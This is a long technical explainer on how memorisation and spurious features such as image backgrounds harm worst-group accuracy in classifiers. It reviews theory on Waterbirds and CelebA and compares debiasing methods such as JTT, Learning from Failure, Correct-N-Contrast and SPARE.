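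The theorem's second part removes the noise features (N = 0), so the classifier can't memorise. With a majority fraction of 1 − 1/2,001, σ²_core = 1 and σ²_spu = 0, minimising the upweighted loss gives a worst-group error below 1/4 as both groups grow. Upweighting does matter here, and the best solution for the whole population puts zero weight on the spurious feature.

The theorem's conditions are extreme. They require 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, whereas Waterbirds has 19. The training set must have at least 200,000 examples, and at that size the variance of the spurious feature can be no more than about 0.004. The theorem proves that a perfect fit can fail this badly, but it doesn't predict how badly a classifier will do on the benchmarks.

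### Varying the majority and the noise

Sagawa and colleagues simulated less extreme cases. They generated 3,000 examples, each with 100 core and 100 spurious features, and fitted upweighted logistic regression to random nonlinear combinations of those features. In the standard setting, 90% of the examples were in the majority, and the noise variance was 100 for each core feature and 1 for each spurious feature. Averaging 100 features divides the noise variance by 100, so this setting is close to the worked example.

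The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit all the training data. Very large models levelled off at around 55%, with high error on the minority groups and very low error on the majority groups. When pure noise replaced the spurious features, a large model had the lowest worst-group error, so capacity alone didn't cause the high error on minority groups.

They then varied the two quantities that appear in the propositions. Extra capacity hurt the worst group more as the majority grew, but when the groups were the same size, large models beat all the small ones. Making the spurious features less noisy, with the core features unchanged, also increased the harm from extra capacity. This harm appeared only when the majority was large enough and the spurious features were informative enough compared with the core features. Average error fell as model size increased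 in every setting.

### Why discarding majority examples works

Upweighting can't reduce the norm needed to fit the data with the core feature relative to the norm needed with the spurious one, but removing majority examples can. Suppose we keep all 50 minority examples from the worked example and only 50 of the 950 majority examples. Any weight on the spurious feature now helps one half of the data exactly as much as it hurts the other half, so the best spurious weight is zero. Fitting the data with only the spurious feature therefore takes a squared norm of 100, the same as memorising every example, while fitting it with only the core feature takes about 47. On average, the smallest-norm separator ignores the spurious feature, and its error on new minority examples falls from 79% to 16%.

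Sagawa and colleagues tested this on real images by *subsampling*, randomly discarding examples until every group was the same size as the smallest. This left 3.4% of the CelebA training set and 4.6% of Waterbirds. On CelebA, a large network trained on the subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best upweighted network, a small one trained on all the data. Their average errors were 11.1% and 11.3%. After subsampling, larger models did better both on the worst group and on average. However, the method needs a group label for every training example.

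Idrissi and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy stayed stable in long training runs with subsampling but sometimes declined with reweighting. Balancing only the classes is less reliable. LaBonte and colleagues point out that randomly discarding landbirds until they match the number of waterbirds also discards some landbirds on water. In the Waterbirds dataset, this would leave about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, and worst-group accuracy fell.

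Memorisation may not be the only reason subsampling works. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation without noise features. The maximum-margin boundary depends on the most extreme examples, and a large sample usually contains more extreme values than a small one. For a Gaussian, the largest of n values is roughly √(2·log n) standard deviations above the mean. If the majority group spreads out far enough, its examples surround the minority examples of the same class, and those minority examples then have no effect on the boundary. Subsampling gives the groups a similar spread. If the data have a hard limit, as in a uniform distribution, large and small samples reach almost the same extremes and subsampling doesn't help.

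Chaudhuri and colleagues kept a trained ResNet-50's features fixed and refitted the last layer on group-balanced data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. When they reduced the features to four numbers per image, accuracy rose almost as much, from 66% to 89% and from 40% to 83%. A linear classifier with four inputs can hardly memorise individual photographs. But the features came from a network already trained on the full data, so memorisation could have affected them during that training. Chaudhuri and colleagues say only that the tails of the data might contribute.

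### What the linear model leaves out

Real training stops long before the limit. Soudry and colleagues show that after t steps the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps. A run of 300 epochs on Waterbirds with batches of 128 takes about 11,000 steps, so halving the distance that remains would take over 100 million. Group DRO and ERM can therefore produce different models, as they did on Waterbirds, even though they have the same limit in the linear theory.

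The limit also depends on how the model is trained. Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive optimisers such as Adam, common for language models, lead to a different solution from plain gradient descent. Byrd and Lipton found that weight decay and batch normalisation (rescaling a network's internal values within each batch) restored some of the effect of example weights, but dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) did not. Xu and colleagues extend part of their analysis to nonlinear networks, but only those where multiplying all parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. This excludes networks with bias terms, which most practical networks have.

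In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) doubt that linear models are adequate here. They studied regression on two groups whose inputs look alike but relate to the output differently. In a linear model with little noise in the outputs, extra parameters made predictions for the minority worse. In a model with random nonlinear features, extra parameters always improved those predictions. Nonlinearity can't be the whole explanation, because Sagawa and colleagues also used random nonlinear features and found harm. However, Sagawa and colleagues studied classification with an upweighted minority and a spurious feature, whereas Maity and colleagues' inputs contain nothing that distinguishes the groups.

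Sagawa and colleagues concede that their argument relies on the spurious feature being less noisy than the core feature. This assumption is doubtful for photographs, where the bird itself usually settles the label, and it may also be unnecessary. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) analyses a linear task in which the core feature determines the label perfectly and the spurious feature adds no information. Maximising the margin still produces a classifier that depends more on the spurious feature than on the core feature, even without overparameterisation. The paper proposes loss functions that push all examples towards the same margin, and these reduced reliance on spurious features in several image and language tasks.

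The linear model also starts with core and spurious features already separated from the noise. A deep network has to learn its features during training or adapt them from pretraining, and features for the background may become usable well before features for the bird.

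## How the order of learning leaves minority examples to be memorised

The smallest-norm argument describes the limit of training, which real networks never reach. The features a network relies on when training stops also depend on the order in which it learned them. On data like Waterbirds, a network usually learns the background first, because the background is easier to recognise than the bird, and it soon classifies nearly all the majority images correctly. Most of the remaining loss then comes from the minority images. If the network can memorise these faster than it can learn to recognise the birds, the loss gets close to zero before it has learned much about birds, and almost no gradient remains to change the network.

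### How the gradient moves from one feature to the next

For a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, each step of gradient descent adds a small multiple of this sum to the weights:

(1/n) · Σ (1 − pᵢ)·yᵢ·xᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label of example i. At the start every pᵢ is about 0.5, so all examples count equally. Once an example's pᵢ reaches 0.99, it counts a fiftieth as much as it did at the start.

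Suppose 100 of 1,000 training examples are in the minority. The core feature equals y, the spurious feature equals 5a, and each example has its own noise vector with a squared length of 600, orthogonal to all the others. The table shows how fast each part of the input changes a minority example's margin at a learning rate of 1.

| Stage | Core feature | Spurious feature | The example's own noise |
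|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | +0.50 | −10.00 | +0.30 |
| Spurious feature learned | +0.18 | 0.00 | +0.54 |

The spurious feature dominates at first because it is five times as large. Its weight grows five times as fast, and each unit of that weight moves the score five times as far, so its effect is 25 times as large. The 100 minority examples cancel only part of this effect.

The spurious weight stops growing when the model gives the label suggested by the background a probability of 90%. If p is the probability the model gives the correct label, the 900 majority examples then have 1 − p = 0.1 and the 100 minority examples have 1 − p = 0.9, so their effects on that weight cancel. From then on, a minority example's own noise raises its margin three times as fast as the core feature does. As the model uses this noise to fit the minority examples, their 1 − p falls, the majority's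 effect on the spurious weight becomes larger than theirs, and the weight starts growing again.

In general, memorisation is faster than learning the core feature at this stage if the squared length of a noise vector is more than twice the number of minority examples. The number matters because all examples push the core weight in the same direction, whereas each noise vector helps only its own example. Here, learning the core feature would be faster with more than 300 minority examples.

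### The same data with and without noise

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) analysed a model of this kind. Like Sagawa and colleagues' linear model, it has a core feature, a spurious feature and noise features specific to each example. The noise features are d Gaussian numbers with variance σ²_ε. The model adds a factor γ that sets how quickly the classifier learns the spurious feature. The attribute a matches the label y with probability ρ in training and 0.5 in testing. In their simulations, they set ρ to 0.9 and γ to 5, and trained with ERM.

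Without the noise features, the classifier first learned the spurious feature and got the majority right. The minority examples still had a high loss, which the classifier could reduce only by relying more on the core feature. It did so, and then classified new examples from both groups correctly.

With the noise features, training began the same way, but the classifier then used the noise to fit the minority examples. It classified every training example correctly but misclassified new minority examples. The spurious correlation was equally strong in both runs, so Bayat and colleagues attribute the failure to the combination of that correlation and memorisation. The same difference between runs appeared when they added a second spurious feature.

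### Theorem 2.2

Their theorem covers a linear model trained on cross-entropy plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖². It assumes λ → 0, n → ∞, λ√n → ∞ and ρ > 0.501 in training, and has three parts:

- The classifier gets every training example right, with probability tending to 1.
- If σ_ε → 0, its prediction for a new example is y, with probability tending to 1.
- If σ_ε stays above some positive value, d ≫ log n and γ ≫ σ_ε·√(d/m), where m is the number of majority examples, its prediction for a new example is a, with probability tending to 1.

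In the third part, accuracy on new examples tends to 100% for the majority and 0% for the minority.

In the proof, letting λ go to zero makes the penalty too weak to prevent a perfect fit. The condition λ√n → ∞ stops λ from shrinking too fast, and Bayat and colleagues use it to argue that memorised noise hardly affects predictions on new examples. The condition ρ > 0.501 means the attribute agrees with the label more often than not. The many noise dimensions keep the noise vectors nearly orthogonal, as in the earlier linear model.

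Squaring the condition on γ gives γ²m ≫ σ²_ε·d. The right side is the squared length of a noise vector, and the left side measures how strongly the majority examples reinforce one another through the spurious feature. When the left side is much larger, the classifier fits the majority examples using the background, so memorising them is unnecessary.

The conditions printed for the third part are too weak. Its proof relies on a theorem from *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. The theorem requires the minority to be less than a tenth of the data and d to be at least a constant times k·log(3n), where k is the number of minority examples. With a fixed minority share, k grows in proportion to n, so log n dimensions are far too few. A classifier that follows the background has to use noise to classify all k minority examples correctly, and with random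 noise in d dimensions that is almost always impossible once k is much above 2d. The result is plausible under the stronger conditions.

The outcome therefore depends on whether the model has enough capacity to memorise the minority, which can be much less than it would need to memorise the whole training set. *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* reports an experiment in which a linear model with 300 weights was trained on 1,000 examples, about 100 of them in the minority. The model was not overparameterised, yet it reached 100% accuracy on the training data, with about 90% on new majority examples and 30% on new minority ones. Its overall accuracy on test data with the correlation reversed was still below chance after 50,000 epochs.

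### Do networks learn the simple feature first?

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns before complex ones, or instead of them. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits a 2020 demonstration by Shah and colleagues. Each image joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck, and either half was enough to determine the label. The trained networks used only the digit, so swapping the photograph did not change their predictions. Larger networks, regularisation and ensembles made no difference. This dataset has no minority examples, so a network that has learned the digits has no errors to correct. The 2026 paper got networks to use the photographs by treating the largest components of their weights as the most important features.

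On Waterbirds, Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, cut images of landbirds on land into bird and background and ran a ResNet-50 on each part during training. The scores for the background alone settled much sooner than those for the bird alone. They also proved, for a linearised network, that early in training the expected loss is below log 2 (the loss of a 50% guess) on every majority example and above it on every minority example if

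β_s·(2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is the majority's share of the data. In Waterbirds α is 0.95, so the background would only have to be about 11% stronger than the bird.

*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for two-layer networks trained on squared loss. Early in training, a spurious feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to the feature's squared size times the difference between how many examples in each class have it. In Waterbirds, 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds have water backgrounds, a difference of 873.

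*Position* (2026) cites evidence that networks learn differences between class averages before more complicated statistics, but raises the possibility that they favour frequent patterns, which happen to be simple in most data, rather than simplicity itself. Results on Waterbirds can't settle this, because almost every image supports the background rule, making it frequent as well as simple.

Networks also don't always learn the core and spurious features one after the other. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained networks on artificial data where they could set the complexity of each feature. When both features were "staircase" functions, which a network learns piece by piece, the networks learned them at the same time. This is a problem for methods that look for minority examples among early errors, because there may be no point when the network has learned only the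 spurious feature.

### Self-influence on Waterbirds

High training accuracy does not show how a network fitted an example. *Self-influence* is a more direct measure:

self-influence of example i = p(yᵢ | xᵢ) after training with i − p(yᵢ | xᵢ) after training without i

If a network gives a photograph of a gull in a forest a 98% chance of showing a waterbird when the photograph is in its training set, but only 30% when it is left out, the photograph's self-influence is the difference, 0.68. The 30% is a held-out prediction, so high self-influence in a well-fitted example means the network would have predicted that example badly without training on it.

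Computing self-influence exactly for Waterbirds would take 4,795 extra training runs, one for each image. Bayat and colleagues instead used TRAK, which estimates the effect of each training image from saved versions of the network. Under ERM, minority images tended to have higher self-influence than majority images of the same class. Group DRO lowered self-influence for waterbirds on land. Bayat and colleagues' own training method, which uses held-out predictions, lowered it for all groups and made it more similar across them.

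The account predicts high self-influence, but high self-influence doesn't prove that the network used accidental details. If only one training photograph shows a pelican in a forest, leaving it out also removes useful information about pelicans. Examples from any small group will tend to score higher for this reason.

### Looking for memorisation in particular neurons

In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) tried to find the parts of a network that memorise. They trained a ResNet-50 on CelebA and took 100 images of blond men and 100 of people from the other groups. For each image, they repeatedly switched off the neuron (here, a whole channel of a convolutional layer) that mattered most to that image and least to a random batch of others, until the prediction flipped. They had to switch off considerably fewer neurons to flip the predictions for blond men.

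That could mean only that the network was less confident about blond men, since a prediction close to the decision boundary flips easily however the network arrived at it. This explanation is harder to square with a second result, that switching off the neurons found for one blond man raised test accuracy on the worst group in about 75% of cases. If those neurons had helped the network recognise blond hair on men in general, accuracy on new blond men should have fallen.

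Their method, FairDropout, is designed to confine memorisation to particular neurons. It splits one layer's neurons into a shared set, active for every example, and a memorising set, from which each training example gets its own fixed random selection. At test time it switches off all the memorising neurons. In a CelebA network with 20% of the layer shared, worst-group test accuracy levelled off at about 45% with the memorising neurons on and about 80% with only those neurons switched off.

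This is the closest thing to a causal test in a real network, though the result has other possible explanations. Switching off most of a layer might make the network predict "blond" more often, which would help blond men whether or not the neurons had memorised anything. Worst-group accuracy also depends heavily on the size of the shared set. In another CelebA comparison, it was 71.7% with a fifth of the layer shared but 56.1% with half shared. In a broader benchmark, with settings chosen without group labels, the gains over ERM were smaller on CelebA (75.6% against 69.1%) and MultiNLI (70.3% against 66.4%) but large on Waterbirds (77.8% against 57.6%).

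In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that memorise minority examples in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. Switching off up to three neurons changed training accuracy by as much as 12.0 points on a minority group but at most 2.2 points on a majority group. Accuracy on new minority images stayed fairly stable, as expected if the neurons had only memorised training images.

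Their network, however, is poorly suited to studying memorisation. It correctly classified only 47.8% of its training landbirds on water and 69.6% of its training waterbirds on land, whereas the networks of Sagawa et al. reached 100% training accuracy on their worst group. Any damage to a network will also affect accuracy more in a group where its predictions are uncertain, so the 12-point change, equivalent to about 22 landbirds on water, is weak evidence. You et al. then fine-tuned the network so that its features stayed similar when these neurons were removed, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 16.9 points. But the procedure also puts more emphasis on examples that are difficult for the network, which could raise worst-group accuracy by itself.

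### Does memorisation cause the failure or hide it?

The network starts relying on the background before it memorises examples, so memorisation can't be what starts that reliance. Sagawa and colleagues stopped an ERM network after one epoch on Waterbirds, when it had memorised almost nothing, and it was already failing on the worst group. Fitting the remaining images later hides this failure from anyone who looks only at training accuracy. It is unclear whether fitting them also stops the network from correcting the failure.

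A network that gets new examples at every step never sees one twice, so it has nothing to memorise. If memorisation is what prevents the correction, such a network should eventually learn the core feature. Qiu, Kuang and Goel trained a two-layer network this way, and it learned the core feature perfectly, even when the spurious feature agreed with the core feature 99% of the time. Simpler spurious features and stronger correlations mostly slowed this learning. They also found that slower learning of the core feature went with worse results when the data were limited.

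*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) shows that the delay can be long enough to matter. In its data, the label depends on whether two inputs of ±1 differ (the core feature), while a third, spurious input agrees with the label except in a minority share λ of examples. Training again uses new examples at every step. If λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even after enough steps for the network to learn the core feature if the spurious one were absent. Once the majority examples have large margins, they contribute little gradient, and the core feature almost stops growing.

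Failure over a limited training run therefore doesn't require memorisation. With larger values of λ, the simulated networks did start to learn the core feature, at around step 500, and kept the spurious feature in a separate set of neurons. LaBonte and Muthukumar have a formula for the delay in an idealised version with one neuron:

time to overtake = log(√g / w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)·g), where g = log((1 − λ)/λ)

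Here w₀ is the initial size of the core weight. If w₀ is 0.01, the time is about 13 units with a 10% minority and 59 with a 1% minority. Yang and colleagues describe another way a classifier can fail without memorising. When the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core feature, the output on majority examples depends almost entirely on the spurious feature by the end of the early phase they analyse.

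If memorisation is part of the problem, more data should help, because more minority examples are harder to memorise. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, found that networks moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features as the training set grew. They explain this without memorisation, as a trade-off between a rule's complexity and how much it helps predict the data, so the finding is consistent with both explanations.

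Preventing memorisation does not necessarily make a network learn the core feature. Strong weight decay kept Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network from fitting most of its worst training group on Waterbirds, but accuracy on new images from that group also fell. Weight decay makes it harder both to memorise photographs and to learn about birds. The network that fitted the whole group did far better on new minority images than the one stopped after an epoch, so it must have learned something general about birds while fitting the minority.

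Extra capacity does not always make a model rely more on the shortcut. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) reports that, on a synthetic task, larger models were more robust when the difficulty stayed the same, while a model of fixed size relied more on spurious features as the task got harder. The core feature may be easier for a larger model to learn, which would offset its greater ability to memorise.

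Bayat and colleagues accept that memorisation can be harmless. They trained regression models to predict a smooth curve from one core feature, adding random errors to the targets and noise features of different scales to the inputs. At a noise scale of 0.0001, the model learned the curve and used the noise features only to fit the errors, so it predicted well on new inputs. At 0.001, the noise features were large enough for the model to use them to fit much of the data, and it learned the curve only partly.

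## Finding minority examples by making the model underfit

When group labels are missing, checking which training examples a fully trained network gets wrong doesn't find the minority examples, because the network makes almost no training errors. The ERM networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence correctly classified at least 99.9% of every training group.

Their weakened ERM networks did make training errors. With strong weight decay, the Waterbirds network misclassified about 115 training images, including 36 of the 56 waterbirds on land, so nearly a third of its errors came from a group with 1.2% of the data. After a single epoch, the network misclassified 52 of the 56, but these were only 8% of its about 660 errors. Qiu and colleagues use the term *intervention* for a change to standard training, such as early stopping or heavy regularisation, that makes the model's errors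 reveal the minority.

### Just Train Twice

The best-known method that intervenes is Just Train Twice (JTT), by Liu and colleagues. It has four steps:

1. Train an *identification model* with ERM for T epochs, stopping before it can fit everything.
2. Collect the *error set*, which is every training example that this model misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example from the error set λ times and every other example once.
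4. Train a second model on the new set with ERM.

If λ is 1 or the error set is empty, the result is ordinary ERM. Liu and colleagues chose T, λ and the other settings by the second model's worst-group accuracy on the validation set. This gave T = 60 and λ = 100 on Waterbirds, and T = 1 and λ = 50 on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the first model trained slowly over its 60 epochs because its learning rate was a hundredth of the one they chose for ERM. Its weight decay of 1.0 also limited how closely it fit the training data, in addition to early stopping.

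| Dataset | ERM, worst group | JTT, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | JTT, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 95.6% | 88.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 82.4% | 78.6% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 92.6% | 91.1% |

Without group labels for the training data, JTT closed an average of 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, ranging from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. Average accuracy fell by about four points.

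### What the error sets contain

Liu and colleagues then used the training group labels to check the error sets against the group on which ERM had the lowest test accuracy. They measured *recall*, the share of that group in the error set, and *precision*, the share of the error set that belongs to that group.

| Dataset | Group's share of training data | Precision (share of error set) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
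| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

On Waterbirds, the error set therefore includes 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but about four fifths of it is something else. Liu and colleagues also list how over-represented each group is, which is enough to work out roughly what the error set contains and what the second model trains on:

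| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share of training data | Share after upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 1% | 16% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22% | 48% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 3 | 73% | 13% |

More than half of the error set comes from a majority group, waterbirds on water, probably because waterbirds are the rarer class. The error set also leaves out over 60% of the landbirds on water. Upweighting it still lowers the share of the data in which the background matches the bird from 95% to 61%.

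The majority images in the error set are useful. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they used the true group labels to upweight exactly the groups that go against the correlation, it reached only 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA. On CelebA those groups include women who are not blond, already the largest group, so upweighting them does little to correct for the rarity of blond hair. JTT partly corrects for rare classes as well as for the spurious correlation.

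On CivilComments, it may only balance the labels. Toxic comments are about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mention, and non-toxic comments are almost absent from it. The error set is about 11% of the training data, close to the share of toxic comments. An identification model that labelled nearly everything "not toxic" would produce such a set. Liu and colleagues concede that balancing the labels does about as well as group DRO on this dataset. On MultiNLI, the error set is around 30% of the training data, and the worst group is only about twice as common in it as in the full data, which is consistent with the small gain there.

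Liu and colleagues tested whether it matters which images from each group end up in the error set by replacing every Waterbirds image in it with a random one from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, to 86%, which is well within the noise. However, the swap could barely change the waterbirds on land, because 49 of the 56 were already in the set. The test is more informative about landbirds on water and waterbirds on water, where there were many other images to choose from.

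A coarser swap, which replaced images only according to whether the background matched the bird, did lower accuracy. A random image with a matching background is usually a landbird on land, so this swap also removed most of the extra waterbirds. Liu and colleagues suggest that JTT had picked out especially informative examples. They also mention the changed label balance as a possible reason, which seems the better explanation given the result of the first swap.

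### When to stop the first model

JTT depends on stopping the identification model at the right time. When Liu and colleagues varied T from 20 to 100 epochs on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 and lower outside that range. If T is too large, the model fits the minority and the error set empties. If T is too small, Qiu and colleagues write, the error set approaches the entire training set. With two unequal classes, it is more likely to approach the rarer class, which reduces JTT to balancing the classes. For example, a model that always answers "landbird" misclassifies every waterbird and no landbirds.

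### Why not keep updating the error set?

CVaR DRO (for "conditional value at risk") also needs no group labels, but it updates its selection of difficult examples as the model changes. It minimises the average loss over the fraction α of training examples that currently have the highest loss. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, its worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds, 64.4% on CelebA, 68.0% on MultiNLI and 60.5% on CivilComments, below JTT on all four.

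On Waterbirds, the best α was 0.2, which selected 959 images, although the worst group, waterbirds on land, has only 56. At some points in training, even this large set contained as few as 20% of them. On CelebA, the best α matched the share of blond men in the data. The selected set had slightly higher precision than JTT's error set, but it was so small that it included only 13% of the blond men.

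To test whether the updating was to blame, Liu and colleagues changed JTT so that it replaced the error set with the second model's own errors every K epochs:

| Error set updated | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|
| Every 10 epochs | 77.1% |
| Every 20 epochs | 72.1% |
| Every 30 epochs | 86.8% |
| Every 50 epochs | 88.6% |
| Never (standard JTT) | 86.7% |

Frequent updates clearly hurt. Occasional ones did not, though 88.6% is too close to 86.7% to count as an improvement. Liu and colleagues leave open why frequent updates hurt. A plausible reason is that once the second model has fitted the upweighted minority images, they are no longer errors, so they lose their extra weight at the next update. The extra weight would then go to images that the model now gets wrong, perhaps because of the upweighting.

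### Learning from Failure

Changing the example weights continually can still work if they come from a separate model. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) trains two networks side by side. The first is trained to be biased towards easy examples, and its losses help set the weights for the second. The first network isn't trained with those weights itself, so upweighting an example doesn't help it fit that example.

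To make the first network biased, they replace cross-entropy with *generalised cross-entropy*:

ℓ = (1 − p^q)/q

Here p is the probability of the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.5, an example with p = 0.81 keeps 90% of its cross-entropy gradient, while one with p = 0.04 keeps only 20%. Ordinary cross-entropy gives the largest gradients to examples the model gets wrong. The factor p^q shrinks those gradients the most, so the network is less likely to learn more than the easy pattern.

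The second network trains on ordinary cross-entropy, with each example weighted by

W = (first network's loss) / (first network's loss + second network's loss)

Suppose the first network gives a gull in a forest a 1% chance of being a waterbird and the second gives it 50%. The losses are 4.6 and 0.69, so W is 0.87. For a gull at sea, with probabilities of 99% and 90%, W is 0.09.

Nam and colleagues tested how much the special loss matters on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, standard training reached 50.3% accuracy and the full method reached 74.0%. When they trained the first network with ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy fell to 49.9%, no better than standard training. That network had partly learned the digits, so its errors were less useful for finding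 the minority images.

The method also needs a spurious feature that is easier to learn than the core feature. Nam and colleagues reversed the task so that the network was trained to predict the colour, and the digit became the spurious feature. Standard training then reached 99.97% accuracy on the test images, which left nothing to correct, and majority and minority examples had nearly indistinguishable losses during training.

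Liu and colleagues found that Learning from Failure reached 78.0% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds and 77.2% in CelebA, well above ERM but below JTT.

### Correct-N-Contrast

JTT uses the first model only to set each example's weight. *Correct-N-Contrast*, by Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), uses it to decide which examples the second model should treat as similar. The first model labels the same data it trained on, so they regularise it to stop it memorising the labels. On Waterbirds and CelebA they use the same strong weight decay as Sagawa and colleagues. They pick the candidate first model with the *largest* gap between average and worst-group validation accuracy, since it should rely most on the spurious feature.

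They then cluster the training examples by the first model's features, using as many clusters as there are classes, and treat each example's cluster as the model's prediction for it. These predictions matched the background in 94.7% of Waterbirds images and gender in 84.0% of CelebA images.

The second model trains on comparisons. Take a waterbird that the first model also called a waterbird, probably because it was on water. The method compares it with

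- *positives*, which have the same label but a different prediction (mostly waterbirds on land), and
- *negatives*, which have a different label but the same prediction (mostly landbirds on water).

If z is the feature vector of the first image, scaled to length 1, the *contrastive loss* for a positive z⁺ is

−log [exp(z·z⁺/τ) / (Σ exp(z·positive/τ) + Σ exp(z·negative/τ))]

where τ is a setting that controls how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar images. The loss falls as the waterbirds' features become more alike and as the landbirds' features move away. Features for the background are no help with either, because the positives differ from the first image in background and the negatives share it. Zhang and colleagues give this loss a weight of 0.75 and ordinary cross-entropy 0.25.

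Correct-N-Contrast reached 88.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA. The CelebA result is over seven points above JTT's and nearly equal to group DRO's 88.9%, though its average accuracy there was four points lower than group DRO's. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR), which leaves the first model's training unchanged, reached 82.0% on CelebA. Qiu and colleagues, who developed AFR, accept that Correct-N-Contrast does better on this dataset. They argue that reweighting itself may be the limitation, because they found no weights based only on the label and the first model's predictions that would balance CelebA's groups.

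Contrastive training also lost somewhat less accuracy than JTT when predictions were wrong. On a coloured-digit dataset, Zhang and colleagues used the true colours as predictions, then replaced each with a random colour with 10% probability. Worst-group accuracy fell from 80.6% to 61.3% for Correct-N-Contrast and from 78.4% to 53.8% for JTT, so both methods need a reasonably good first model.

### SPARE

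Early in training, a network that relies on backgrounds gives waterbirds on land a lower waterbird score than waterbirds on water, even when it classifies both correctly. SPARE, which Yang and colleagues based on their analysis of early training, uses this difference to find minority examples. It trains the network for one or two epochs, clusters the outputs within each class, and then samples examples from small clusters more often. In the simplest case, an example's chance of selection is inversely proportional to the size of its cluster, so every cluster gets the same total weight.

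In 2024, Yang and colleagues reported that SPARE reached worst-group accuracy of 91.6% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, slightly above their figures for group DRO. They found that JTT mistook many minority examples for majority ones, which is consistent with the landbirds on water missing from JTT's error set. Better groups explained only part of the improvement. When they applied JTT's upweighting to SPARE's groups on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 91.6% for SPARE itself.

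They also tried SPARE on Restricted ImageNet, a collection of photographs in nine broad classes with no spurious feature known in advance. From the clusters, they noticed that the network associated green leaves with insects and often misclassified frogs as insects. After training with SPARE, accuracy on the frogs that went against this pattern rose from 80.8% to 92.3%. All the published scores for that group are multiples of 1/26, so it may have only 26 test images, in which case the gain amounts to three more frogs classified correctly.

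### What the interventions cost

Tuning the settings that weaken the first model takes a lot of compute. A single long run can supply identification models for several values of T, but evaluating each one requires training a second model. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues tried three values of T and three combinations of learning rate and weight decay, which gives nine candidates before choosing λ. Correct-N-Contrast also needs several first models with different regularisation.

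The tuning also requires group labels on the validation set, without which JTT's worst-group accuracy falls sharply. The set can be small. When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT on 119 Waterbirds images, a tenth of the usual validation set, it still reached 86.9%, but with half as many images it dropped to 76.0%. On CelebA, 993 images were enough. SPARE is easier to tune because the search covers only the first few epochs, but Yang and colleagues still used validation group labels to choose among them on the benchmarks.

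Finally, a model weakened to find minority examples is unsuitable as the final classifier, so JTT and Correct-N-Contrast have to train another. For JTT (Just Train Twice), this more than doubles the training time, because the second training set repeats each example in the error set λ times. With λ = 100, the 257 images in the Waterbirds error set become 25,700, and one pass through the training set takes 6.3 times as long as before. On CelebA it takes about five times as long. Yang and colleagues estimate that JTT needs five to six times as much computation as ERM, while Qiu and colleagues, who compared training hours, found that it took about three times as long on average.

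By the same measure, Correct-N-Contrast took about 6.5 times as long as ERM, while AFR took 6% longer than ERM. Most of Correct-N-Contrast's time goes to the contrastive stage. On CelebA, Zhang and colleagues needed 3 hours to train the first model and 32 to train the second. On Waterbirds, where the first model makes few errors and so limits the number of comparisons, the two stages took 1.5 and 1.8 hours. SPARE avoids most of this extra time because its first stage lasts only an epoch or two and its sampling doesn't enlarge the training set. Yang and colleagues report that it takes about as long in total as one ordinary training run.

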